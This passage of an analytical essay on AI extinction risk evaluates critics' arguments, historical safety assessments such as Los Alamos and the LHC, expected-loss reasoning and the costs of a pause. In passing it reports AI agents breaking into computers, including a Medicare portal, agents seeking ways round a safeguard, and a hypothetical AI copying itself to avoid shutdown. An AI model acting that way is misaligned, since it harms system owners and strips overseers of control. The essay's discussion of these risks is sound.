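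The uneven abilities of late-2026 systems give him some support. Mowshowitz finds that they are still remarkably bad at writing. In *AI #197*, from early December, he describes GPT-6.2 Astra, then the latest frontier model, as more intelligent than its predecessor but worse in many practical ways. But a system can write worse than a good essayist and still endanger the world's computers. The same issue covers joint statements by American security agencies and large technology companies about recent advances in cryptography and hacking, with the companies urging a rapid move to stronger encryption.

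Even if LeCun is right about language models, he is predicting the failure of one method. He left Meta to develop another, and if it succeeds, it will produce machines as capable as people. His argument could justify expecting them later or choosing a different safety plan, but it can't rule out a future need for one.

Marcus's case against extinction by 2030 is stronger, and it doesn't depend on AI progress stopping. Killing everyone would require controlling a great deal of physical equipment, much of which doesn't exist yet. Even *AI 2027*, which assumes extraordinarily fast industrial growth, doesn't reach extinction until mid-2030. Anyone who expects it sooner would have to explain how AI could cause it with the power stations, factories and robots available in the next three years.

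Marcus does not conclude that people can relax, so quoting him as a reason to do nothing misrepresents him. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* reports that he disagreed with the timing in Coxon's warning but called its account of how the two companies think disconcerting and plausible. CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) reports that he signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems, but did not sign the extinction statement that May.

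### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The pause letter set off a quarrel that continues today. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes a budding conflict between people most concerned about what AI is doing to society now and those most concerned about what more powerful AI might do later. The side people took was becoming part of their identity.

Emily Bender made the first group's case when she called AI doomsaying a huge distraction from discrimination, surveillance, data theft and the exploitation of workers. Matteo Wong of The Atlantic called the doomsaying a decoy. Ng, who cites them both, wrote in 2023 that when regulators spend hours on stopping AI from launching nuclear weapons, they have less time for privacy or competition law, which would cost technology companies money.

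Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested one version of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered in advance what they would measure. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, others read headlines about harm it does today, such as bias and misinformation, and others read about its benefits. The researchers then asked participants how worried they were about various risks.

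Reading catastrophic headlines about AI made people more worried about catastrophe but did not change their concern about immediate harms. This is evidence against the claim that talk of catastrophe crowds out other worries. In all the groups, people were much more worried about immediate harms than about extinction.

This is good evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed supply of worry. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a year of headlines, because the participants read only a few and answered straight away. It also doesn't address Ng's example, which was about officials' time. A parliamentary committee has a limited number of sitting days, and a charity that funds work on one danger can't spend the same money on another. To find out whether extinction risk crowds out other work in legislatures and charities, someone would have to count bills, hearings and grants.

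In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Korman (2026) discusses an OpenAI agent that breached an online portal of Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. He sees the breach as a mundane security failure and thinks AI companies' fixation on a coming "machine god" is making such failures worse. That fixation could well do so if a company hires philosophers when it needs people to secure its networks. But people who fear a loss of control also want to stop agents from getting into systems where they don't belong, so both groups need the same safeguards on this problem.

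Pinker makes the most serious charge, that warnings can cause the disasters they are about. *Enlightened concerns of tomorrow*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes his earlier argument that fear of hypothetical disasters helped drive the nuclear arms race of the 1960s and the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and that a constant "drumbeat of doom" also changes people's behaviour for the worse. AI may be another example, as he notes the irony that many of the people driving the race to release ever stronger models come from the community that warned about them. The post rightly objects that he gives no way of weighing such harm against a possible catastrophe, and no level of risk at which concern would become reasonable. His examples are reasons to warn carefully and without panic, but they don't help anyone decide when a warning should be withheld.

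A related argument appeals to AI's benefits. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* invites readers to replace "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" and notice how much more plausible it sounds. AI could help design vaccines, including one against engineered viruses, and deal with asteroids or climate change, so a ban might deprive us of tools we need.

The argument that AI would protect us from other dangers depends on the size of each risk. Suppose all other threats add up to a 2 per cent chance of human extinction this century, and AI would halve it. AI would then make extinction less likely overall only if its own risk was below 1 per cent. Even eliminating every other threat would remove only that 2 per cent. The argument can therefore persuade someone who already thinks the danger from AI is tiny, but it gives nobody else a reason to think so. Protections such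 as vaccines would also be no help against an AI system that controlled their production.

### Marketing, regulation and psychology

By December 2025, Ng was asking why people who know a lot about AI warn of extinction. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025), he argued that such warnings can attract investors and bring heavier rules for competitors, including those that publish their models openly. He added that fear attracts attention easily and lets a company or a politician play the saviour.

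Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* is ruder and adds another motive, which is that insiders want people to accept AI as inevitable so that the public argues about how to build it rather than whether to. The article also points out that nearly everyone who made such predictions went straight back to work. Marcus had made the same point when he asked the signatories of the 2023 statement why they were building AI if they believed the statement.

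Some insiders did stop. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* lists Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, and several others besides Hinton and Coxon. Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown within days of Coxon's resignation, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI quickly agreed. That counts against the claim that insiders never want to slow down, though Defector has a point that slowing down doesn't settle whether to continue. The people who stayed may be inconsistent, but they can still be right about the danger.

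Even if every motive on Ng's list is real, those motives are not evidence that the risk is low. The smoke alarm salesman gives the same warning at every door, so the family learns nothing from it about their own house. They should think a fire is as likely as they did before he came, not less likely because he is on commission.

A motive usually weakens testimony without making it worthless. An executive might warn of danger 90 per cent of the time if it were real and 80 per cent of the time if it weren't, because the warning helps the company either way. A reader who had put the chance of danger at 10 per cent should raise it to about 11 after hearing the warning. The motive justifies giving the warning little weight, but lowering the original 10 per cent would require evidence about AI.

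The same goes for arguments about what sort of people worry. Alexander accuses Pinker of saying, or helping others to say, that people fear AI because they are male or lead "unconventional lifestyles". Pinker answers that he has never attacked Alexander personally and that criticizing an idea is not attacking the person who holds it. They can't both be right about what Pinker has done, but their dispute has no bearing on how dangerous AI is.

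Some remarks about people contain a usable argument. In a comment reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Pinker complained that the people who worry about AI share a bad habit with parts of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. He wrote that they begin with a couple of assumptions and then add one dubious step after another. The association with effective altruism is worthless as evidence, but the complaint about dubious steps is a good objection to any argument that has them. A reader can test it on Carlsmith's argument, for example, by asking which step deserves a much lower probability than he gave it.

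### The prophecies that failed

One reason given for dismissing the worry is that every generation has panicked about a new machine. Ng commends an essay on this by the investor Marc Andreessen, and a website that collects examples. People once feared that elevators would cause brain fever and that recorded sound would harm babies, and they called the car "the devil wagon". About ten years before Ng wrote, Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking were warning about AI. The latest wave of warnings felt similar to Ng, though he noticed that it was more intense and that prominent scientists had joined it.

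The usual reply is that if a prophecy of extinction had come true, nobody would have survived to record it. However dangerous the past was, anyone alive to look back on it will find that every such prophecy failed. On this view, we can learn nothing from a perfect record of failure.

Humanity's survival is still some evidence about the risks it has faced. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty expert marksmen and finds himself alive after they shoot. He couldn't have observed his own death, but he would be foolish to conclude that there was nothing to explain. The marksmen probably meant to miss. Suppose humanity had survived twenty inventions that someone thought would end the world. Our chance of surviving them all would have been 12 per cent if each had carried a 10 per cent risk, and 98 per cent if each had carried a risk of one in a thousand.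 Our survival would therefore favour the lower figure by about eight to one. Not every philosopher accepts this reasoning. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that using survival as evidence makes us underestimate the risk of disasters that would have prevented us from existing.

The reply also doesn't excuse most failed prophecies, because they were about disasters that would have left plenty of witnesses. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, and billions of people lived to see that he was wrong. Failures like his show that intelligent people with data can be confidently mistaken about catastrophe, which is a good reason to want more than an expert's alarm.

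A list of past inventions can't show what AI will do, because that depends on whether AI resembles them. Elevators, for example, don't make plans or copy themselves. Someone who thinks AI is like an elevator in the ways that matter needs to argue for it, and that argument should be about AI's abilities and goals.

### The same tests for people who warn

People who fear extinction use the same kinds of weak arguments. The March 2023 letter gathered more than 30,000 signatures, and campaigners still point to the names on the May statement. Signatures are useful evidence against the claim that the worry is a fringe belief, but they can't show how a disaster would happen.

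People who warn about AI also point, correctly, to their opponents' financial interests. Ng runs a fund that starts AI companies, LeCun has a company of his own, and the founders of Mechanize make their living by automating work. Each of them deserves the same skepticism as Amodei. But their financial interests don't refute Barnett and colleagues' point that training adjusts a network far more directly than evolution adjusts a brain. Similarly, Pinker's failed predictions about GPT-3 don't refute what he says about ambition.

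Some people who warn of extinction don't commit to one version of their argument. Barnett and colleagues complain that they would like to answer their critics but can find no standard argument or single text that the AI safety community accepts, so anyone who refutes one version may be told that the real case is somewhere else. One reader of their essay replied that it is unreasonable to insist on empirical evidence and refuse every other kind. Both have a point. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, which is neither side's fault, but people who warn about it can at least choose one version of their argument and say what would make them give it up.

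The AI Futures Project did better than most by putting dates on its story. Pinker mocks the year 2027, which was six weeks away when he wrote and which the team had called its most likely year. He doesn't mention that the team meant the most likely year for AGI to arrive. In the passage he quotes, the killing comes three years later. The team also said its middle estimates were somewhat later than 2027. If people are still doing most AI research themselves when 2029 arrives, anyone will be able to see that the team was wrong about something it stated clearly.

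## Deciding when a small risk may be set aside

Some fears about the end of the world deserve dismissal. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb asked whether it might set the air on fire. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Edward Teller's calculations suggested that the heat of the explosion could start runaway nuclear fusion in the atmosphere. He took them to Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division. Arthur Compton, another senior physicist on the project, later said that it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind", as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The physicists worked out what such a fire would need to spread and concluded that it couldn't spread.

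### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

About four-fifths of the air is nitrogen. At a high enough temperature, nitrogen nuclei fuse and release energy, which could heat the neighbouring air until it fused too. But very hot air also loses energy, mainly because its electrons give off radiation that escapes through the transparent air around it. The reaction could spread only if fusion produced energy faster than radiation carried it away.

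Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up this comparison in 1946. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that the nuclei react whenever they collide hard enough. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was smallest at around 100 billion degrees, where losses were about 1.6 times gains, but only bombs far bigger than any then planned could have heated enough air to that temperature.

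This dismissal had weaknesses, some of which the three men admitted. They wrote that the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis, and they recommended further work. They finished their report a year after the first test, and wartime secrecy had kept outsiders from checking whatever reasoning the project relied on at the time. Physicists have since examined the problem publicly. In 1979 two of them calculated that igniting the oceans would require both a 20-million-megaton bomb and twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the water contains.

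### Black holes near Geneva

Before CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, started the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), some people feared that its collisions would make microscopic black holes that would swallow the Earth. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) replied in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* that cosmic rays, which are particles from space, constantly hit the Earth, some with far more energy than the collider can supply. By their count, cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on the Earth and a billion on the Sun without destroying either.

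The physicists themselves pointed out a gap in this comparison. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would move so fast that it might pass through the Earth, while one made in the collider might be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues therefore added other arguments. Physicists expect such black holes to evaporate almost at once, though nobody has observed this happening. If they lasted, most would carry an electric charge, so the Earth would have stopped billions of them by now and we would have noticed. If they lasted and had no charge, they could escape from the Earth but not from white dwarfs, which are extremely dense stars. They would have destroyed those stars long ago, yet astronomers can still see white dwarfs.

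Four of the five authors worked at CERN, so it mattered that outsiders checked their work. CERN had its Scientific Policy Committee, a group of 20 external scientists, review the report, and five of them, including a Nobel laureate, examined it in detail. In the *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*, they endorsed the original report's conclusion and noted that its analysis of black holes assumed the worst wherever the physics was uncertain. They also said that applying the evidence from white dwarfs to much more powerful colliders would require further work.

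### Rutherford's moonshine

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper. While walking in London, he realized that if an atom split by one neutron released two, those could split two more atoms, and so on. After 80 doublings there would be enough neutrons to split every atom in nearly half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard didn't yet know which element would work, and his first guess, beryllium, was wrong, but less than twelve years later atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

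Rutherford had a reason for what he said, although the story is usually told as a warning about arrogant experts. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) explains that he was discussing bombarding atoms with protons, which is a hopeless way to produce power. The historian John Jenkin, whom the same post cites, suspects that Rutherford foresaw a terrible weapon and wanted to put people off. If Rutherford meant what he said, his mistake was to conclude from the failure of one method that every method would fail. He left out neutrons, which came up in the same session. Nature's account of the meeting, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), includes the prediction that the neutron would prove "a very powerful weapon of research".

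Anyone who concludes that AI can never be dangerous because language models have some flaw is making Rutherford's mistake. RAND's study of nuclear war is much closer to the work at Los Alamos, because the researchers named a mechanism, supposed that an AI fired every warhead there is, and gave reasons that other people can check. Nobody can yet do the same for the goals of an AI system. Nitrogen nuclei behave the same way everywhere, while some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack looked for a way round a safeguard. It would be unfair to demand that critics supply a proof the subject doesn't allow, but without one they can't be as confident as the physicists were.

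### When the safety argument is wrong

Even a careful calculation may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is the risk on condition that the argument behind it is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full risk is

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

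Suppose physicists put the risk of an experiment at one in a billion, but one in a thousand such arguments has a serious flaw. Suppose also that if their argument is flawed, the risk is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total risk is about a thousand times what the physicists calculated, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that they made a mistake.

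| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance that it is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | about 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 per cent | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 9.99 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 1 in 10 | 10 per cent | 90 per cent |

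One flawed argument in a thousand is not a pessimistic guess. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if they all faced as much scrutiny as the leading journals do. The weapons scientists at Los Alamos were right that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but they were wrong about Castle Bravo, the hydrogen bomb they tested in 1954. They expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. An American collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the argument for its safety. Their corrected version put the risk even lower, so a flawed argument doesn't always mean there is danger.

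Michelangelo Mangano, who helped to write CERN's safety report, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). The physics may well imply a number like that, but the chance that a group of people has made a mistake is never that small. The CERN physicists had several arguments, which is better than having one, provided that the arguments don't share a weakness. Ord and colleagues praised this approach but wanted more work on the chance of error before CERN relied on the report alone.

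The same reasoning makes extreme estimates of the risk from AI hard to defend. LeCun has put it below 0.01 per cent. To keep that estimate while allowing a one in ten chance that his reasons are wrong, he would have to believe that the risk in that case was still below 0.1 per cent. Near-certainty of doom has the same problem, as the last row of the table shows. Arguments about how future AI systems will behave must fail far more often than one time in a thousand, since nobody can test them yet.

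### Eight million expected deaths

If about 8 billion people are alive, even a 0.1 per cent chance of killing them all amounts to 0.001 × 8 billion, or 8 million expected deaths. This is an average over 1,000 cases, in 999 of which nobody dies and in one of which everybody does. Expected loss is a way to compare a small chance of an enormous loss with a larger chance of a smaller one. The figure here leaves out everyone who would have been born later, which Ord and colleagues think may be the greatest part of the loss.

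A 0.1 per cent chance of human extinction over a century is too large to set aside by the standard American nuclear regulators use for reactor accidents. In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that, for a person living near a nuclear plant, the risk of a quick death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of dying in all other accidents. Roughly one American in 2,000 dies in an accident each year, so the limit is about one in 2 million a year. A 0.1 per cent chance of extinction over a century is one in 100,000 a year for every person on Earth, or twenty times the limit. To meet the limit, the risk of extinction would have to stay below about one in 20,000 per century.

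To protect a few hundred passengers at a time, aircraft designers have to meet a limit that looks stricter. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the target for all of an aircraft's systems together is less than one accident in 10 million flying hours. About 100 possible faults in a large aircraft could each cause a fatal crash, so the limit for each is a hundredth of the total, or one in a billion per hour.

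Neither limit transfers directly to AI. The aviation target was derived from accident records, which don't exist for extinction. People also accept larger risks when they choose them and benefit from them. About one American in 8,000 dies on the roads each year, and few people want to ban cars, though that risk is twelve times the yearly risk in the extinction example. But society survives road deaths and can build safer cars, and a driver in Ohio doesn't put someone in Peru at risk.

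### Tiny numbers and enormous stakes

Expected loss can also lead to absurd results, as in the thought experiment philosophers call Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises in return to save 10³⁰ lives by magic. Even if you give him only one chance in 10²⁰ of telling the truth, the expected gain is 10 billion lives. If you still refuse, he can promise more. Reasoning from expected loss can therefore justify anything if the person using it is free to invent both the stakes and the probability.

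*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) responds to this objection to its principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before we should listen to a warning. The paper illustrates the principle with the Challenger space shuttle, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. Its answer to the objection is that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. People do claim such probabilities, but critics think those are invented too, and repeating a claim of 10 per cent doesn't make it better founded.

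A more useful test is whether the argument still works when the stakes are smaller. A 0.1 per cent chance of an accident that kills a million people amounts to 1,000 expected deaths, and governments regularly spend money to prevent fewer than that. Someone who finds that probability believable for an AI accident therefore has reason for some concern even if extinction is not at stake. The mugger's argument fails this test, because nobody would pay for one chance in 10²⁰ of saving a million people.

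It also helps to ask whether the opposite action could be just as dangerous. Ord and colleagues discuss the objection that, by their reasoning, nobody should ever drop a pencil, since we can't rule out that doing so would destroy the world. They reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. For AI there are plausible mechanisms for disaster, and the risks of building it and of not building it don't obviously cancel.

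### What caution costs

Not building advanced AI would also do harm. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths through better medicine (the figure is invented). Each year of delay would then mean about 6 million more deaths. If a one-year pause removed the whole of a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction, it would save 8 million expected lives and be slightly worth it. If it removed only a tenth of that risk, it would save 800,000 and do more harm than good. If the risk were 10 per cent, removing a tenth of it would save 80 million expected lives.

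People who agree about the value of human life can still disagree about a one-year pause in AI development, because they differ on how large the risk is or how much a pause would reduce it. Counting future generations strengthens the case for a pause, since a delay postpones AI's benefits while extinction ends them for good. But a pause might not reduce the risk at all if companies wasted the year or if only the most careful ones observed it.

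To stop AI, a government would also need the power to find out who owns large computers and decide who may use them for what, and it might exempt its own army. Narayanan and Kapoor warn in *AI as Normal Technology* that keeping AI in a few hands concentrates power and makes everyone depend on those few not to fail. This is a serious drawback, because a government with sole control of powerful AI could use it to rule without its citizens' cooperation. But it doesn't justify having no rules, since a race without rules could also leave one company or state far ahead of everybody else.

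### Taking a risk seriously without halting AI

Researching a risk costs much less than halting a technology, so research takes less evidence to justify. Suppose a billion-dollar research programme would reduce the risk of extinction by a thousandth of its present size. If the risk is 0.1 per cent, the programme would save an expected 8,000 lives at $125,000 each. American transport officials value preventing one death at about $13 million, so the programme would be well worth funding. At a risk of one in 100,000, each life would cost $12.5 million, which is about break-even. At one in a billion, each would cost $125 billion, and the money should go elsewhere. The thousandth is a guess, but even if it is ten times too high, the programme is worth paying for at a risk of 0.1 per cent.

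RAND's researchers are concerned about the risk but oppose halting AI. Vermeer wrote in Scientific American that shutting AI down makes sense only if people don't care much about its benefits, and that in fact they care a great deal. He would not give up those benefits to avoid "a potential but highly uncertain catastrophe". He still supports AI safety research, and thinks even people who don't believe in the risk of extinction should support it, because it also reduces smaller harms that are more certain to happen. His argument against a complete shutdown is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to a short pause or a limit on the most dangerous systems, because either would leave most of the benefits in place.

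Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) accepts that the problem is real and supports continued alignment research, but argues that policymakers should spend most of their time on more urgent harms. Those priorities depend on timing. The article called general intelligence "remote" and said progress had slowed. AI systems have since learned to complete much longer tasks, which weakens the case for leaving the problem until later.

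Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means making society better at withstanding and recovering from whatever goes wrong. It has the advantage that nobody has to predict which disaster will come. Its weakness is that a society can recover only from a disaster that leaves it in charge. Several measures are still worth taking whether one puts the risk at 10 per cent or close to zero:

| Measure | Reason for someone who thinks extinction very unlikely | Reason for someone who fears it |
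|---|---|---|
| Better detection of new diseases | Natural epidemics will come anyway | Isolated communities get more warning of an engineered plague |
| Fewer nuclear weapons, and more time to check alarms | False alarms happened long before AI | An AI error is less likely to start a war, and more people would survive one |
| Monitoring of the most powerful greenhouse gases | They warm the climate | They could make the Earth uninhabitable |
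| Power and food supplies that people can run by hand | Storms and hackers cause blackouts | People keep the ability to do without AI |
| Independent tests of AI agents and compulsory reports of accidents | Agents have already broken into other people's computers | Developers learn about bad goals while mistakes are survivable |
| Research on how to control AI systems | Customers want products that do as they are told | Nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence |

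Vermeer recommends the first three and the last. They require far less sacrifice than a halt, though not all are easy, since governments have tried for decades to reduce nuclear arsenals.

People will keep disagreeing about whether to stop developing more capable AI. Those who oppose a halt today could still say what evidence would change their minds, such as independent testers finding that an AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown. Governments could agree in advance how they would respond to such a finding, and check that they were able to carry out that response.
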